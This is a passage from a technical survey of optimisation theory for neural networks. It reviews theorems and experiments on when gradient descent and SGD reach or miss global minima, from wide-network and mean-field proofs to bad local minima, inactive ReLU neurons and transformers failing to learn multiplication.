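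The objection casts doubt on whether the theorems explain why SGD fits random labels, not on the theorems or the observation itself. For instance, the network that learned modular addition formed its circuits during training, which is hard to reconcile with features that stay almost fixed.

Chizat and Bach's *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport* (2018) allows features to change by dividing the sum over the m hidden units by m instead of √m. The output is then an average over units, and each unit has to move substantially before the average changes. As m grows, the network can be described by a distribution of units instead of a list of individual weights, which physicists call a mean-field limit. The output is linear in this distribution, so a squared-error loss is convex in it.

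Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, because the flow can only move existing units and cannot create one in an empty region of weight space. The theorem therefore requires the starting distribution to cover all directions. If the flow then converges, it converges to a global minimum, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes. Du and colleagues point out that the result needs an infinitely wide layer and treats ReLU units only formally. An and Lu (2023) write in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Lojasiewicz condition* that researchers have not fully established mean-field convergence for deep networks. The mean-field theory describes networks that learn features but offers a weaker guarantee.

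### A condition on the starting point

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, dropped the requirement of great width. His condition concerns a ball of radius r around the starting weights w₀, for a loss that is never negative. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L in the ball, leaving out points where L is already zero. If

4·L(w₀) < r²·α

then gradient flow stays in the ball and converges exponentially fast to a point of zero loss. Gradient descent does the same if its steps are small enough. The existence of such a point is part of the conclusion, so nobody has to check it beforehand.

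The condition limits how far descent travels. In the ball, ‖∇L‖ is at least √α·√L, so √L falls by at least √α/2 per unit of distance. The path is therefore at most 2√(L(w₀)/α) long, which the condition makes less than r.

In the two-weight network, a start at (3, 0) satisfies the condition with r = 1.5, since the left side is 2 and the right side is about 10. A start at (2, 0) narrowly fails, because the right side is at most 2. Descent from there still reaches zero loss, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A start at (0.01, 0.01) fails for every radius, because the right side is tiny for a small ball, and a larger ball contains the saddle at zero, which makes α zero.

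Chatterjee showed that deep networks of any fixed width satisfy the condition if they meet certain requirements:

- The activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing, which excludes ReLU.
- The inputs are linearly independent, so there are no more training examples than input dimensions.
- The first-layer weights and all biases start at zero, the other hidden-layer weights start positive, and the output weights start positive and large.

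The positive weights keep the effects of different paths through the network from cancelling. The requirement on the inputs is demanding, and CIFAR-10 fails it because it has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. When data do meet the requirement, even a network with a single hidden unit can fit them. Chatterjee therefore makes no claim about ordinary deep learning, where examples far outnumber input dimensions.

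For ordinary random starting weights, he proved only that the probability of success is above zero. His lower bound on that probability is smaller than 1 in 10^160 for a network with two hidden layers of five units, though the true probability may be far higher. In his experiments with networks of that size, the special start steadily reduced the loss by several orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps, averaged over five seeds. Standard random starts did not consistently reach zero error in the same number of steps. They did better with ten units per layer, but could still be noticeably slower than the special start.

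### Adding the noise of SGD

Chatterjee's theorem covers only full gradients. With random batches, noise might push the weights out of the ball before they reach a solution. An and Lu extended the theorem to SGD by adding conditions on the loss and the noise. The starting loss must be below a threshold that depends on the accepted probability of failure, and the loss must be clearly above zero near the edge of the ball. The variance of the noise must be at most proportional to the loss. With small constant steps, SGD then stays in the ball and converges to zero loss with high probability.

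The noise condition is reasonable for a network that can fit every example. With squared loss, the gradient on example i is its error rᵢ times the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, so the gradients on all examples, and the differences between them, shrink along with the errors. At zero loss, every batch gives a gradient of zero and the weights stop moving. A text rarely determines its next word, so a language model's loss does not approach zero and this theorem does not cover its training.

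An and Lu also constructed a case in which the noise is bounded but does not shrink with the loss, and the weights almost surely leave the region even though the step sizes shrink. The construction rotates the noise so that it always pushes in the same direction. Batch noise in ordinary SGD averages to zero, so this is weak evidence that ordinary SGD would leave the region.

Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, proved a similar theorem for a version of SGD in which the weights move continuously with random noise. The theorem requires the starting weights to be close enough to a global minimum, and the noise to be small and to vanish at the minimum. They could verify these conditions only for linear networks, with starting weights much like Chatterjee's. They speculate that in many cases the process would converge from any starting weights,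 because noise would keep moving the weights until they came near a minimum, but leave the proof to future work.

Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, allow noise that does not vanish, and compensate with shrinking steps, large batches and repeated runs. They assume that the global minima form a smooth surface in some region, and that the loss curves upward in every direction leading off it. Each run starts at a random point in a bounded set that overlaps this surface. A run can fail because it starts in the wrong place or moves away from the surface, and a constant κ below 1 accounts for these failures. If the runs are long and the batches large, the chance that all K runs fail is roughly κ^K. Getting this below 1% takes 44 runs for κ = 0.9 and about 4,600 for κ = 0.999. Their worked examples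 are networks with four weights and two weights. The theorem gives little reassurance about a large model that a company trains once.

### Star-convex paths

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, put the assumption on the route that SGD takes instead of on the network or the starting point. They assume that a single setting w* of the weights gives zero loss on every example. A step on example i is star-convex if

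ℓᵢ(w) + ⟨w* − w, ∇ℓᵢ(w)⟩ ≤ 0

This means the downhill direction points towards w* at least as strongly as for a convex loss. If β bounds how fast the gradient of ℓᵢ can change, the squared length of that gradient is at most 2βℓᵢ(w). Together, the two inequalities imply that a step of size η reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 2η(1 − ηβ)·ℓᵢ(w), so if η is below 1/β, no step moves the weights further from w*. Zhou and colleagues proved that SGD converges to a global minimum if the first inequality holds at every step for every minimiser of the sampled example's loss. They also proved that if it holds only when summed over a pass through the data, the distance to w* does not increase from one pass to the next.

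To test the assumption, they trained a fully connected network, an AlexNet and an Inception network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used batches of 128 and constant step sizes, without momentum or other additions. They ran each network until the training loss was near zero and used its final weights as w*. The summed inequality held in every pass on MNIST and after the first several passes on CIFAR-10. The distance to the final weights shrank from pass to pass even while the loss fluctuated. Most single steps also satisfied the inequality, except in the early passes on CIFAR-10 and in the last passes on MNIST, when the loss was already close to zero.

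As in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, Zhou and colleagues took the target w* from the training run itself. They got similar results using weights from several other late passes, but these came from the same runs. The convergence theorem also requires the inequality to hold for every minimiser of the sampled loss, and they checked it for one point at a time. Their results for fully connected networks with 16 to 256 hidden units were more informative. The narrow networks stalled at a loss above zero, and far fewer of their steps were star-convex. Star-convexity therefore seems to accompany successful training, but it may only describe a successful run in hindsight, and the experiment does not establish that it causes the success.

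### Assumptions and guarantees

The theorems differ in how strong their assumptions are about the network, the data and the initialization. In the table, n is the number of training examples.

| Theorem | Width | Data | Starting weights | Steps and noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Infinite | Inputs on a sphere, for a positive definite kernel | Random | Gradient flow, no noise | Outputs follow a fixed kernel; squared loss goes to zero |
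| Du and colleagues | Order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), one hidden layer | No two inputs parallel | Random | Gradient flow or small steps, no noise | Zero training loss, exponentially fast, with high probability |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Polynomial in n and depth | No two inputs too close | Random | Small steps, random batches | Near-zero training loss in polynomial time |
| Chizat and Bach | Infinite, one hidden layer | Mild conditions | Units in all directions | Gradient flow, no noise | Global minimum if the flow converges; no rate |
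| Chatterjee | Any | Linearly independent inputs | Zero first layer, positive hidden weights, large output weights | Small steps, no noise | Zero training loss, exponentially fast |
| An and Lu | Any | Must allow zero loss | Chatterjee's condition and a low loss | Small constant steps; noise shrinks with the loss | Zero loss with high probability |
| Lugosi and Nualart | Any, verified for linear networks | Target that the network can match exactly | Close to a global minimum | Continuous time; small noise that vanishes at the minimum | Zero expected loss with positive probability |
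| Fehrman and colleagues | Any, if the minima form a smooth surface | No requirement of zero loss | Random, repeated K times | Shrinking steps, large batches | Best run close to the global minimum with high probability |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any | One setting fits every example | Any that leads to a star-convex path | Constant steps below 1/β, random order | Convergence to a global minimum |

None of these results applies directly to a large network with ordinary settings. Theorems about dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input, lead to the opposite conclusion under other assumptions, as the next section describes. For networks that can memorise their training data, the experiments are stronger evidence than the proofs.

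The first section's premise that the minimum is unique also fails here, because when there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights usually fit the data exactly. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss, and the loss has the same curvature at all of them. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). On a new input (1, −1), the first solution outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

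Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD on a linear model that starts at zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights. A network in the lazy regime behaves much like a linear model, so its end point also depends on its starting weights. Du and colleagues note that training only the hidden layer and training only the output layer can both reach zero loss, but the resulting networks compute different functions. Smaller weights don't reliably indicate a better solution. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model to MNIST, preprocessing the images halved the test error but raised the size of the smallest exact solution from about 220 to 390. A later section covers the empirical question of whether separate runs of the same network end in solutions that behave differently.

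## Proofs that training can miss the optimum

The theorems in this section give conditions under which training misses the lowest possible loss. The weakest apply only to worst-case data sets, while the strongest apply to ordinary random starting weights and almost any data that the network cannot fit exactly.

### Worst-case hardness

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights lets a three-node network classify every example in a given training set correctly. The network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method, including SGD, solves it quickly for every training set.

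The proof translates a hard problem into a training set, so that suitable weights exist exactly when the problem has a solution. Such data need not resemble photographs or text, and the theorem gives no estimate of how common hard data sets are. The hardness also depends on fixing the size of the network. With as many hidden ReLU units as training examples, an engineer can compute an exact fit directly by choosing a direction in which the inputs have different projections, putting one unit's threshold just below each projection, and solving for the output weights one at a time.

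Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) proved a more recent hardness result in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*. They studied a single attention layer, part of the transformer architecture behind current language models, without its usual softmax step. The layer takes as input several sequences of zeros and ones, in which each state depends only on the one before, and predicts the last state of a new sequence. The expected loss is not convex in the weights, but it is strictly convex in certain sums of products of the weights, and a formula gives the best values of those sums.

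Recovering the weights from the sums is difficult. For sequences of 11 states, there are 660 sums but only 121 weights that affect the output, so there may be no weights that produce the best sums. Finding such weights is NP-hard in general, although the researchers could write them down for sequences of two states. This hardness result again concerns the worst case and does not show that gradient descent on typical sequences ends far from the optimum.

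### Bad local minima exist

Bad local minima are easy to construct. The loss (1 − ReLU(w))² is zero at w = 1, but for every negative w the output is 0, the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. Every negative w is therefore a bad local minimum. Researchers have known how to construct bad minima since the 1980s, according to *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019). It is harder to say whether wide networks with smooth activation functions and ordinary data also have them.

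In 1996 Auer and colleagues showed that the loss of a single neuron can have exponentially many bad minima. Their neuron used the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron with one weight has two training examples, both with target 0.9, and their inputs are 10 and −1. Fitting the first exactly needs w ≈ 0.22, and fitting the second needs w ≈ −2.2. The sum of the two squared errors has a minimum of about 0.20 near w = 0.15 and another of about 0.81 near w = −2.2, with a peak of about 0.88 between them. If the neuron has 20 inputs, and each input has its own copy of these two examples with all other inputs at zero, the minima multiply as they did in the sum of two-valley losses, to 2^20, or about a million, of which only one is global.

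This construction works only because no weight fits both examples. Auer and colleagues also proved that if some weights w* fit all the data, every local minimum of the single neuron's loss is global. Because the sigmoid always increases, moving w towards w* brings the output on each example closer to its target or leaves it unchanged, so the loss can always be reduced until the fit is perfect.

With several neurons, bad local minima can exist even when a perfect fit is possible. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of n ReLU neurons. The target was a network of the same kind with k neurons, whose weight vectors were perpendicular and had length 1. The loss was the expected squared error over normally distributed inputs. When n = k, copying the target's weights gives zero loss.

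Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of k and n up to 20 with n at least k. When n = k, every run with fewer than 6 neurons seemed to reach a global minimum. From 6 neurons up, some runs ended in bad minima, and their share rose with network size, apparently towards 100%. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so each one either came very close to zero or stalled clearly above it.

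A computer almost never lands on a point where the slope is exactly zero, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that a true minimum lay close to where each run stopped. Suppose the gradient at the stopping point has length at most ε, the smallest curvature is λ, and B bounds the third derivatives nearby. At distance t in any direction, the loss is then higher than at the stopping point by at least

t · (λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε)

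If this is positive for some t, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. They checked the condition with arithmetic of guaranteed precision and found minima within 0.000002 of the stopping points. The result extends beyond perpendicular targets because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With enough inputs, almost all target networks of these sizes lead to bad minima.

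Far fewer runs ended in bad minima when the network had one more neuron than the target, and none did when it had two or more extra. This supports the view that overparameterisation makes training easier, at least for networks of up to 20 neurons. Safran and Shamir caution that larger networks with more than one extra neuron might still have bad minima.

A classical theorem seemed to settle the question for wide networks. It stated that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, and at least as many hidden units as training examples, has no bad local minima. Ding and colleagues showed that this is false. They had started out by conjecturing something similar themselves, and had proved it for one and for two training examples. Their proof broke down with three examples and three neurons, and the failure led them to a counterexample. They proved three main results:

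- For common smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid, tanh and swish, and for almost any inputs, there are target outputs for which the loss has a bad minimum. Width and depth make no difference, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The number of examples must exceed roughly the square of the number of inputs.
- For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, a single input and at least five examples, such target outputs fill a region of positive volume, even when there are more hidden units than examples.
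- For activation functions with a straight segment, such as ReLU, bad minima exist for almost all inputs and outputs.

The result for smooth functions is broad, but its proof covers only special target outputs that a random draw would have probability zero of hitting. Other researchers have also proved that sufficiently wide networks have no bad basins, so a bad minimum in such a network cannot be the bottom of a closed pit. Ding and colleagues conclude that wide networks may be easy to train for some reason other than an absence of bad minima. This weakens the argument from the shape of the loss, but it does not affect the wide-network proofs that follow descent from a random start, since they do not need the rest of the landscape to be free of bad minima.

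### ReLU neurons that never switch on

A bad minimum affects the final loss only if training ends there. Several theorems show that training a ReLU network almost certainly ends above the lowest loss. Their proofs use a property of inactive neurons.

A neuron in the first hidden layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), where b is its bias, a weight that does not multiply any input. Suppose w·x + b starts out negative for every possible input, so the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to w or b leave the output at zero, so their gradients are zero. The neuron's outgoing weights multiply an output of zero, so their gradients are zero too. The neuron's input comes straight from the data, so no change elsewhere in the network can switch it on. Momentum and Adam do not help, because they build their steps from past gradients, which were all zero. The neuron stays off throughout training, just as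 a negative w never changes under the loss (1 − ReLU(w))².

If 10 neurons out of 1,000 start out inactive, the run is in effect training a network of 990. To show that it misses the optimum, one has to show that the best network with inactive neurons is strictly worse than the best network without them. Three spare neurons are enough. Suppose there are training examples at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the network's output is right at 0 and 2 but too low by 0.5 at x = 1. Three neurons can produce

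ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.5)

This function is a small tent, equal to 0.5 at x = 1 and zero at the other two examples, so adding it corrects the one error without changing the other predictions. With many inputs, the same construction works along any direction in which the examples have different projections. The neurons could therefore lower the loss, but descent never computes a gradient that would bring them into use.

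This reasoning also gives a minimum size for the optimisation gap in a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let m be the infimum of the mean squared error and N the number of training examples. Any weights with three inactive neurons have a mean squared error of at least m, so at least one example has a squared error of m or more. A tent can remove that error, which lowers the mean by at least m/N. The mean cannot fall below m, so it must be at least m + m/N without the tent. For 50,000 examples, the guaranteed gap is 0.002% of m, though the true gap may be larger.

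A wide enough network will almost certainly have some inactive neurons. If each neuron independently has a 1% chance of starting inactive, the probability that all 1,000 neurons in a network start active is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The probability that fewer than three start inactive is about 0.003.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen turned this into a general theorem in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, trained with squared loss. As the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper, the probability that the training loss stays permanently above its infimum approaches 1 at least exponentially fast. This holds for any sequence of step sizes, even zero or negative ones, because the starting weights alone determine the outcome and later training cannot change it.

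### Why this does not contradict the wide-network proofs

The theorem depends on the assumption that no weights fit the training data perfectly, or more exactly that the infimum of the loss is above zero with a probability that approaches 1. Without this assumption the tent argument fails, because the 990 active neurons may already fit every example, leaving no error for the 10 inactive ones to correct. This is the case in the proofs of zero training loss, where some neurons may also be inactive but the rest are more than enough to fit the data.

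A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs, so the condition can hold for wider and wider networks only if the number of examples grows with the width. Both groups of theorems let the width grow, but those proving that training reaches the optimum keep the data fixed. Language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise, so they are closer to the case of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, though they use a different architecture and loss.

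The chance that a neuron starts inactive also depends heavily on the number of inputs. Under the theorem's definition, a neuron is inactive only if w·x + b is negative for every possible input. For a single input between 0 and 1, with w and b drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance is 3/8. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each between 0 and 1, it is less than 1 in 10^180, because a negative bias has to outweigh the sum of all the positive weights. No network that anyone could build would contain an inactive neuron in this strict sense. A neuron that is off for every training image, but not for every possible input, also gets no gradient. This is more likely because images occupy a small part of the input range, but the theorem includes no estimate of how often it happens.

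### How far above the optimum

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that their theorem does not imply that SGD fails to train networks. Training may still reach a loss close to the infimum. If it does, convergence to a global minimum cannot explain its success.

An earlier, similar result includes a case in which the difference can be calculated. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) proved it for the expected loss of networks with one hidden layer. The result covers the standard weight initialisation in the software library PyTorch. They assume that the network cannot represent the target function exactly, which they say excludes the overparameterised regime. This assumption is often easy to meet, since a ReLU network computes only functions made of straight pieces.

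For the target x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit with k equal straight pieces has an expected squared error of 1/(180k⁴). A network with 1,000 hidden neurons can make about 1,000 pieces, so its lowest loss is about 6 × 10^−15. If the starting weights and biases are standard normal, about 375 of the neurons are inactive from the start, and the remaining 625 can reach a loss of about 4 × 10^−14 at best. Training is then certain to end at more than six times the lowest possible loss, but the difference is far too small to matter to anyone using the network. In practice, slow convergence would probably add much more to the loss.

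Inactive neurons also create bad local minima with many different loss values. If inactive neurons are added to a small network at a local minimum, the larger network computes the same function. Small changes to the new neurons leave them inactive, so the larger network is also at a local minimum. Jentzen and Riekert used this construction to show that the loss of a large network has a hierarchy of local minima with different values. For example, the best solution with a single neuron is still a local minimum in a network of 1,000 neurons. This is a clear exception to the claim that all local minima of large networks have close to the lowest loss. But training would start near that particular minimum only if 999 of the neurons were inactive, which is extremely unlikely, so the exception is little evidence of where typical runs end.

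### When a whole layer is inactive

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, March 2025) removes the condition that the network cannot represent the target. This condition is hard to verify for a concrete learning problem. The paper's theorem is about the expected loss over all possible data and requires only that the average correct output varies with the input. It also covers many other losses, and any activation function that is flat on some interval and not constant everywhere.

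The proof considers the case in which every neuron in one hidden layer is inactive. This is more severe than losing a few neurons, because no information about the input gets past the layer and the network's output is the same for every input. The gradients for that layer and all earlier ones are zero and stay zero. The later layers can still adjust the constant output, but even the best constant is worse than the optimum when the correct output varies.

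For a network of fixed size, the theorem establishes only that the probability of failure is above zero, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that it does not indicate how large this probability is. They show that it approaches 1 only when the depth grows very fast compared with the width. In a ReLU network, a hidden layer after the first is inactive if all its weights and biases are negative, since its inputs are never negative. With three neurons per layer, each of these layers has 12 weights and biases, and the chance that a symmetric random start makes them all negative is 1 in 4,096. A network with 20,000 such layers would then have at least a 99% chance of containing an inactive one. With ten neurons per layer, there are 110 weights and biases, and a network would need more than 10^33 layers to reach the same chance in this way.

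Current networks avoid much of this problem. The theorem covers only fully connected networks. In transformers, connections carry the signal around each layer, so an inactive layer does not cut off the input. Smooth activation functions such as swish have no flat interval. The theorem also holds only if the optimiser leaves a weight unchanged when its gradient has always been zero. Weight decay breaks this condition because it shrinks the weights at every step.

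### Noise that pulls towards a maximum

The inactive-neuron results hold with or without noise, because random batches cannot produce a gradient for a neuron that is off on every example. Even where there is a gradient, noise may not free the weights from every bad point. The guarantees for escaping saddle points quickly assume noise in every direction, and the noise from random batches can behave differently.

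Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, constructed losses on which noise can make SGD converge to a local maximum. Their simplest example has one weight, w, and the loss on a training example x is ½xw². Suppose x is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability. The average of x is −0.1, so the average loss is −0.05w², which has a maximum at w = 0. Plain gradient descent moves away from that maximum from any other starting point.

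SGD with one example per step multiplies w by 1 − ηx. With a step size of η = 1, this factor is 0 when x = 1 and 2.2 when x = −1.2. Once x = 1 comes up, w becomes 0 and stays there. The chance that this has not happened after 20 steps is about one in a million, so SGD converges to the maximum with probability 1. The average of w still grows by 10% per step, because w becomes very large in the rare runs where x = 1 has not come up. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the average alone that SGD escapes the maximum.

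SGD also converges to the maximum with smaller steps, but more gradually. At η = 0.5 the two factors are 0.5 and 1.6. Their average is 1.05, but their product is 0.8, so in a typical run w shrinks by 20% every two steps. In general, SGD converges to the maximum if the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, which here holds for step sizes between about 0.17 and 1.38. Below 0.17 the noise is too weak to overcome the slope, and w moves away from zero. Above 1.38 the steps are so large that w moves away from zero whatever the slope.

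The noise has this effect because it is proportional to w. Far from the maximum, the noise is strong and can push the weight back towards zero, but at the maximum it vanishes, so it cannot push the weight away. Ziyin and colleagues point out that a deep network may have similar noise at the point where all its weights are zero.

Choosing a better step size does not always solve the problem. If η can be at most 1, the best choice in this example is about 0.08, and a typical run then takes about 1,100 steps to move 100 times further from the maximum. Changing the second value of x from −1.2 to −1.02 makes the maximum ten times flatter, but raises the time at the best step size to about 94,000 steps. Flattening the maximum further can make the escape arbitrarily slow.

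Ziyin and colleagues also constructed cases in which SGD prefers a sharp minimum to a flat one, and in which AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converges to a maximum. They designed all of these as worst cases, including one with a very small neural network. For any one of the losses on which SGD gets trapped, a small enough step size lets it escape. The constructions disprove the claim that noise always helps, but they are weak evidence that it harms ordinary training.

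### How long noise takes to find the global minimum

Even noise that acts in every direction may take too long. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimated the number of steps τ that SGD needs to get close to a global minimum. With a small constant step size η, the average is roughly

E[τ] ≈ exp(E/η)

The number E depends on the starting point, the barriers in the loss and the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction, climbing from a valley to a pass ΔL higher has a difficulty of 2ΔL/σ², and going downhill has a difficulty of zero. In simple cases, E is the difficulty of the largest climb that a run may have to make on its way to the global minimum.

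In the two-valley example from the first section, a run that starts in the worse valley has to climb 0.72 to reach the ridge. With σ = 1, the formula gives about 1,300 steps for a step size of 0.2, about 1.8 million for 0.1, and about 3 × 10^12 for 0.05. These figures leave out a factor that the theory does not determine, but they show that halving the step size squares the time. Doubling the batch size has the same effect, since it halves the variance of the noise.

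The largest climb may be off the direct route to the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on a loss with two weights and three valleys. The global minimum was on one side of the middle valley, and on the other side was a valley deeper than the middle one. They ran SGD 500 times for each step size, starting near the middle valley. Some runs went straight to the global minimum. Others first entered the other valley and took far longer to climb out, and these runs dominated the average time. The logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope.

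The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction at every point, so as stated it does not apply to a network with more weights than training examples. Batch noise is a combination of the gradients on individual examples, and there are too few of those to cover every direction. Azizian and colleagues leave to future work the case of networks that fit their data exactly.

If the loss has no bad local minima, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially. If it has only shallow ones, E is small. What counts as shallow depends on the step size and the noise. With η = 0.001 and σ = 1, a barrier of 0.0005 multiplies the time by less than 3, while a barrier of 0.01 multiplies it by about 500 million. Noise can therefore move a run out of shallow minima within an ordinary training time, but hardly ever out of deep ones. Because the step size usually shrinks during training, a run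 still in a deep bad minimum at a late stage is very unlikely to leave it.

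## Tasks a network can represent but training does not learn

The proofs in the previous section do not show how often training misses the optimum by a margin that matters. Small, exactly defined tasks give more direct evidence. If a network learns a task with one training method but not another, some setting of its weights solves the task, so the failure must come from the training. Multiplication is a closely studied example.

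### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, here mostly single digits, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network had two layers with four heads each and started from random weights. The researchers wrote every number with its last digit first, so the network produced the units digit of the product before the tens digit.

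In standard training, each of the 80,800 examples contained only the two numbers and their product. In a method called implicit chain of thought, the examples at first also contained the steps of long multiplication, between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network trained this way got 100% of 1,000 test products right. The network with standard training got about 1% right. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 passes and was no better after 60.

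Standard training also got only about 1% of the training examples right, so it failed at optimisation and not just at generalisation. In its final stage, implicit chain of thought trains the same network on the same examples with the same loss function as standard training. The weights it found were therefore also possible solutions for the standard run, and would have given it a much lower loss. The transformer in the standard run did not memorise the correct products in its training set, although image networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments memorised 50,000 random labels.

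A larger transformer, with 12 layers of eight heads each, also got about 1% right. Greater size may sometimes help, though. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion weights whose accuracy levelled off at 95% when other researchers fine-tuned it on multiplication (trained it further after its general training).

### Which digits the network learns

Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. Digit k of the product comes from a running sum:

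ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢ·bⱼ + r_{k−1}

The product's digit c_k is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the carry r_k is ĉ_k with that digit removed. The units digit c₀ depends only on a₀·b₀, while c₃ depends on four products and a carry that depends on six more.

In the standard run, the network learned c₀, c₁ and the leading digit c₇ almost at once, and c₂ some time later. The leading digit is easy because it depends mainly on the first digits of the two numbers. The network never learned c₃ to c₆. It got about 81% of all digits right, so if the four digits it had learned were always correct, its accuracy on the other four averaged about 62%. It predicted these middle digits better than chance but almost never got all four right together.

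A rough calculation suggests why these digits are hard to learn. It covers only whether c₃ is odd or even, treats the input digits as random, and ignores the carry. The product of two random digits is odd one time in four, so a network that computes none of the four products in c₃ can always output "even" and be right 53% of the time. Computing one product raises this to 56%, two to 63%, three to 75% and all four to 100%. Each product adds little accuracy until the network also computes the others, so early in training the network gains almost nothing by moving towards the full solution.

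Bai and colleagues checked which inputs the networks used by changing one input digit at a time. In the standard network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to changes in the earlier input digits they depend on, but in the successful network they did. Each first-layer head in the successful network attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an intermediate token. The second-layer heads then collected the relevant products.

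The researchers also found a way to train the network without any written steps. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum ĉ_k as the network produced each digit. The loss became

L = L_answer + λ·L_aux

where L_aux is the mean squared error of the predicted sums and λ sets its weight. A linear readout can only predict the sum well if the heads have gathered the right products, so the auxiliary loss gives them a useful gradient before the answers are correct. With this loss the same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

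### Whether the layout causes the difficulty

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from how researchers present the problem. Digits that must be combined are far apart when the numbers are written in a line, but they can be neighbours on a grid. Wei puts the product aᵢ·bⱼ in cell (i, j). The values move diagonally to the first column and add up there, and each cell in that column passes its carry to the next. Every step then involves only a cell and its neighbours.

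Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, to multiply binary numbers. It had 321 weights and learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in samples of 50 to 200 pairs per length.

Wei's result is good evidence that multiplication does not inherently require a network to connect distant digits. It is weaker evidence about what a network can discover through training, because the grid already contains all the partial products and Wei trained the network on single steps computed with the correct rule. That is far more help than Bai and colleagues gave the network in their standard run. The grid was also not enough by itself, since transformers trained on it learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger numbers. Wei tested only binary multiplication.

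In another of Wei's experiments, a network with 81 weights could represent the rule, but training found it with only 3 of 10 seeds. Training succeeded with 9 of 10 seeds at 161 weights and with all 10 at 321. As in Safran and Shamir's experiments, extra weights made the solution much easier to find.

Transformers can also learn multiplication from numbers written in a line. Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as reversing the answer's digits, adding layers and training on short problems before long ones.

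### A local minimum or a plateau

Bai and colleagues infer from the flat losses of the middle digits that the standard run was stuck in a local optimum, but a saddle or a very gentle slope could also produce flat losses. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit learn each digit of the answer semi-independently, and that the losses on different subtasks drop one after another. The model in Bai and colleagues' run might therefore have learned the middle digits with more training, although 60 passes without progress make a short delay unlikely.

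To show that the run had ended near a local minimum, one would first compute the gradient over all 80,800 examples at the final weights, because batch gradients can stay large where the full gradient is zero. If the full gradient were close to zero, one would then find the smallest curvature. A clearly negative value would indicate a saddle. If the value were clearly positive, Safran and Shamir's test could prove that a minimum lies nearby.

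Curvatures near zero would leave the question open. A transformer always has some, because scaling one group of weights up and another down can leave its output unchanged. The three-weight linear network had a saddle with no negative curvature, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes similar saddles in deep nonlinear networks with small starting weights. One could also look for a path from the stalled weights to the successful ones along which the loss never rises. Finding one would show that no barrier traps the run. Bai and colleagues did none of these tests, so we can conclude only that the run stalled.

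### Parity and the missing gradient

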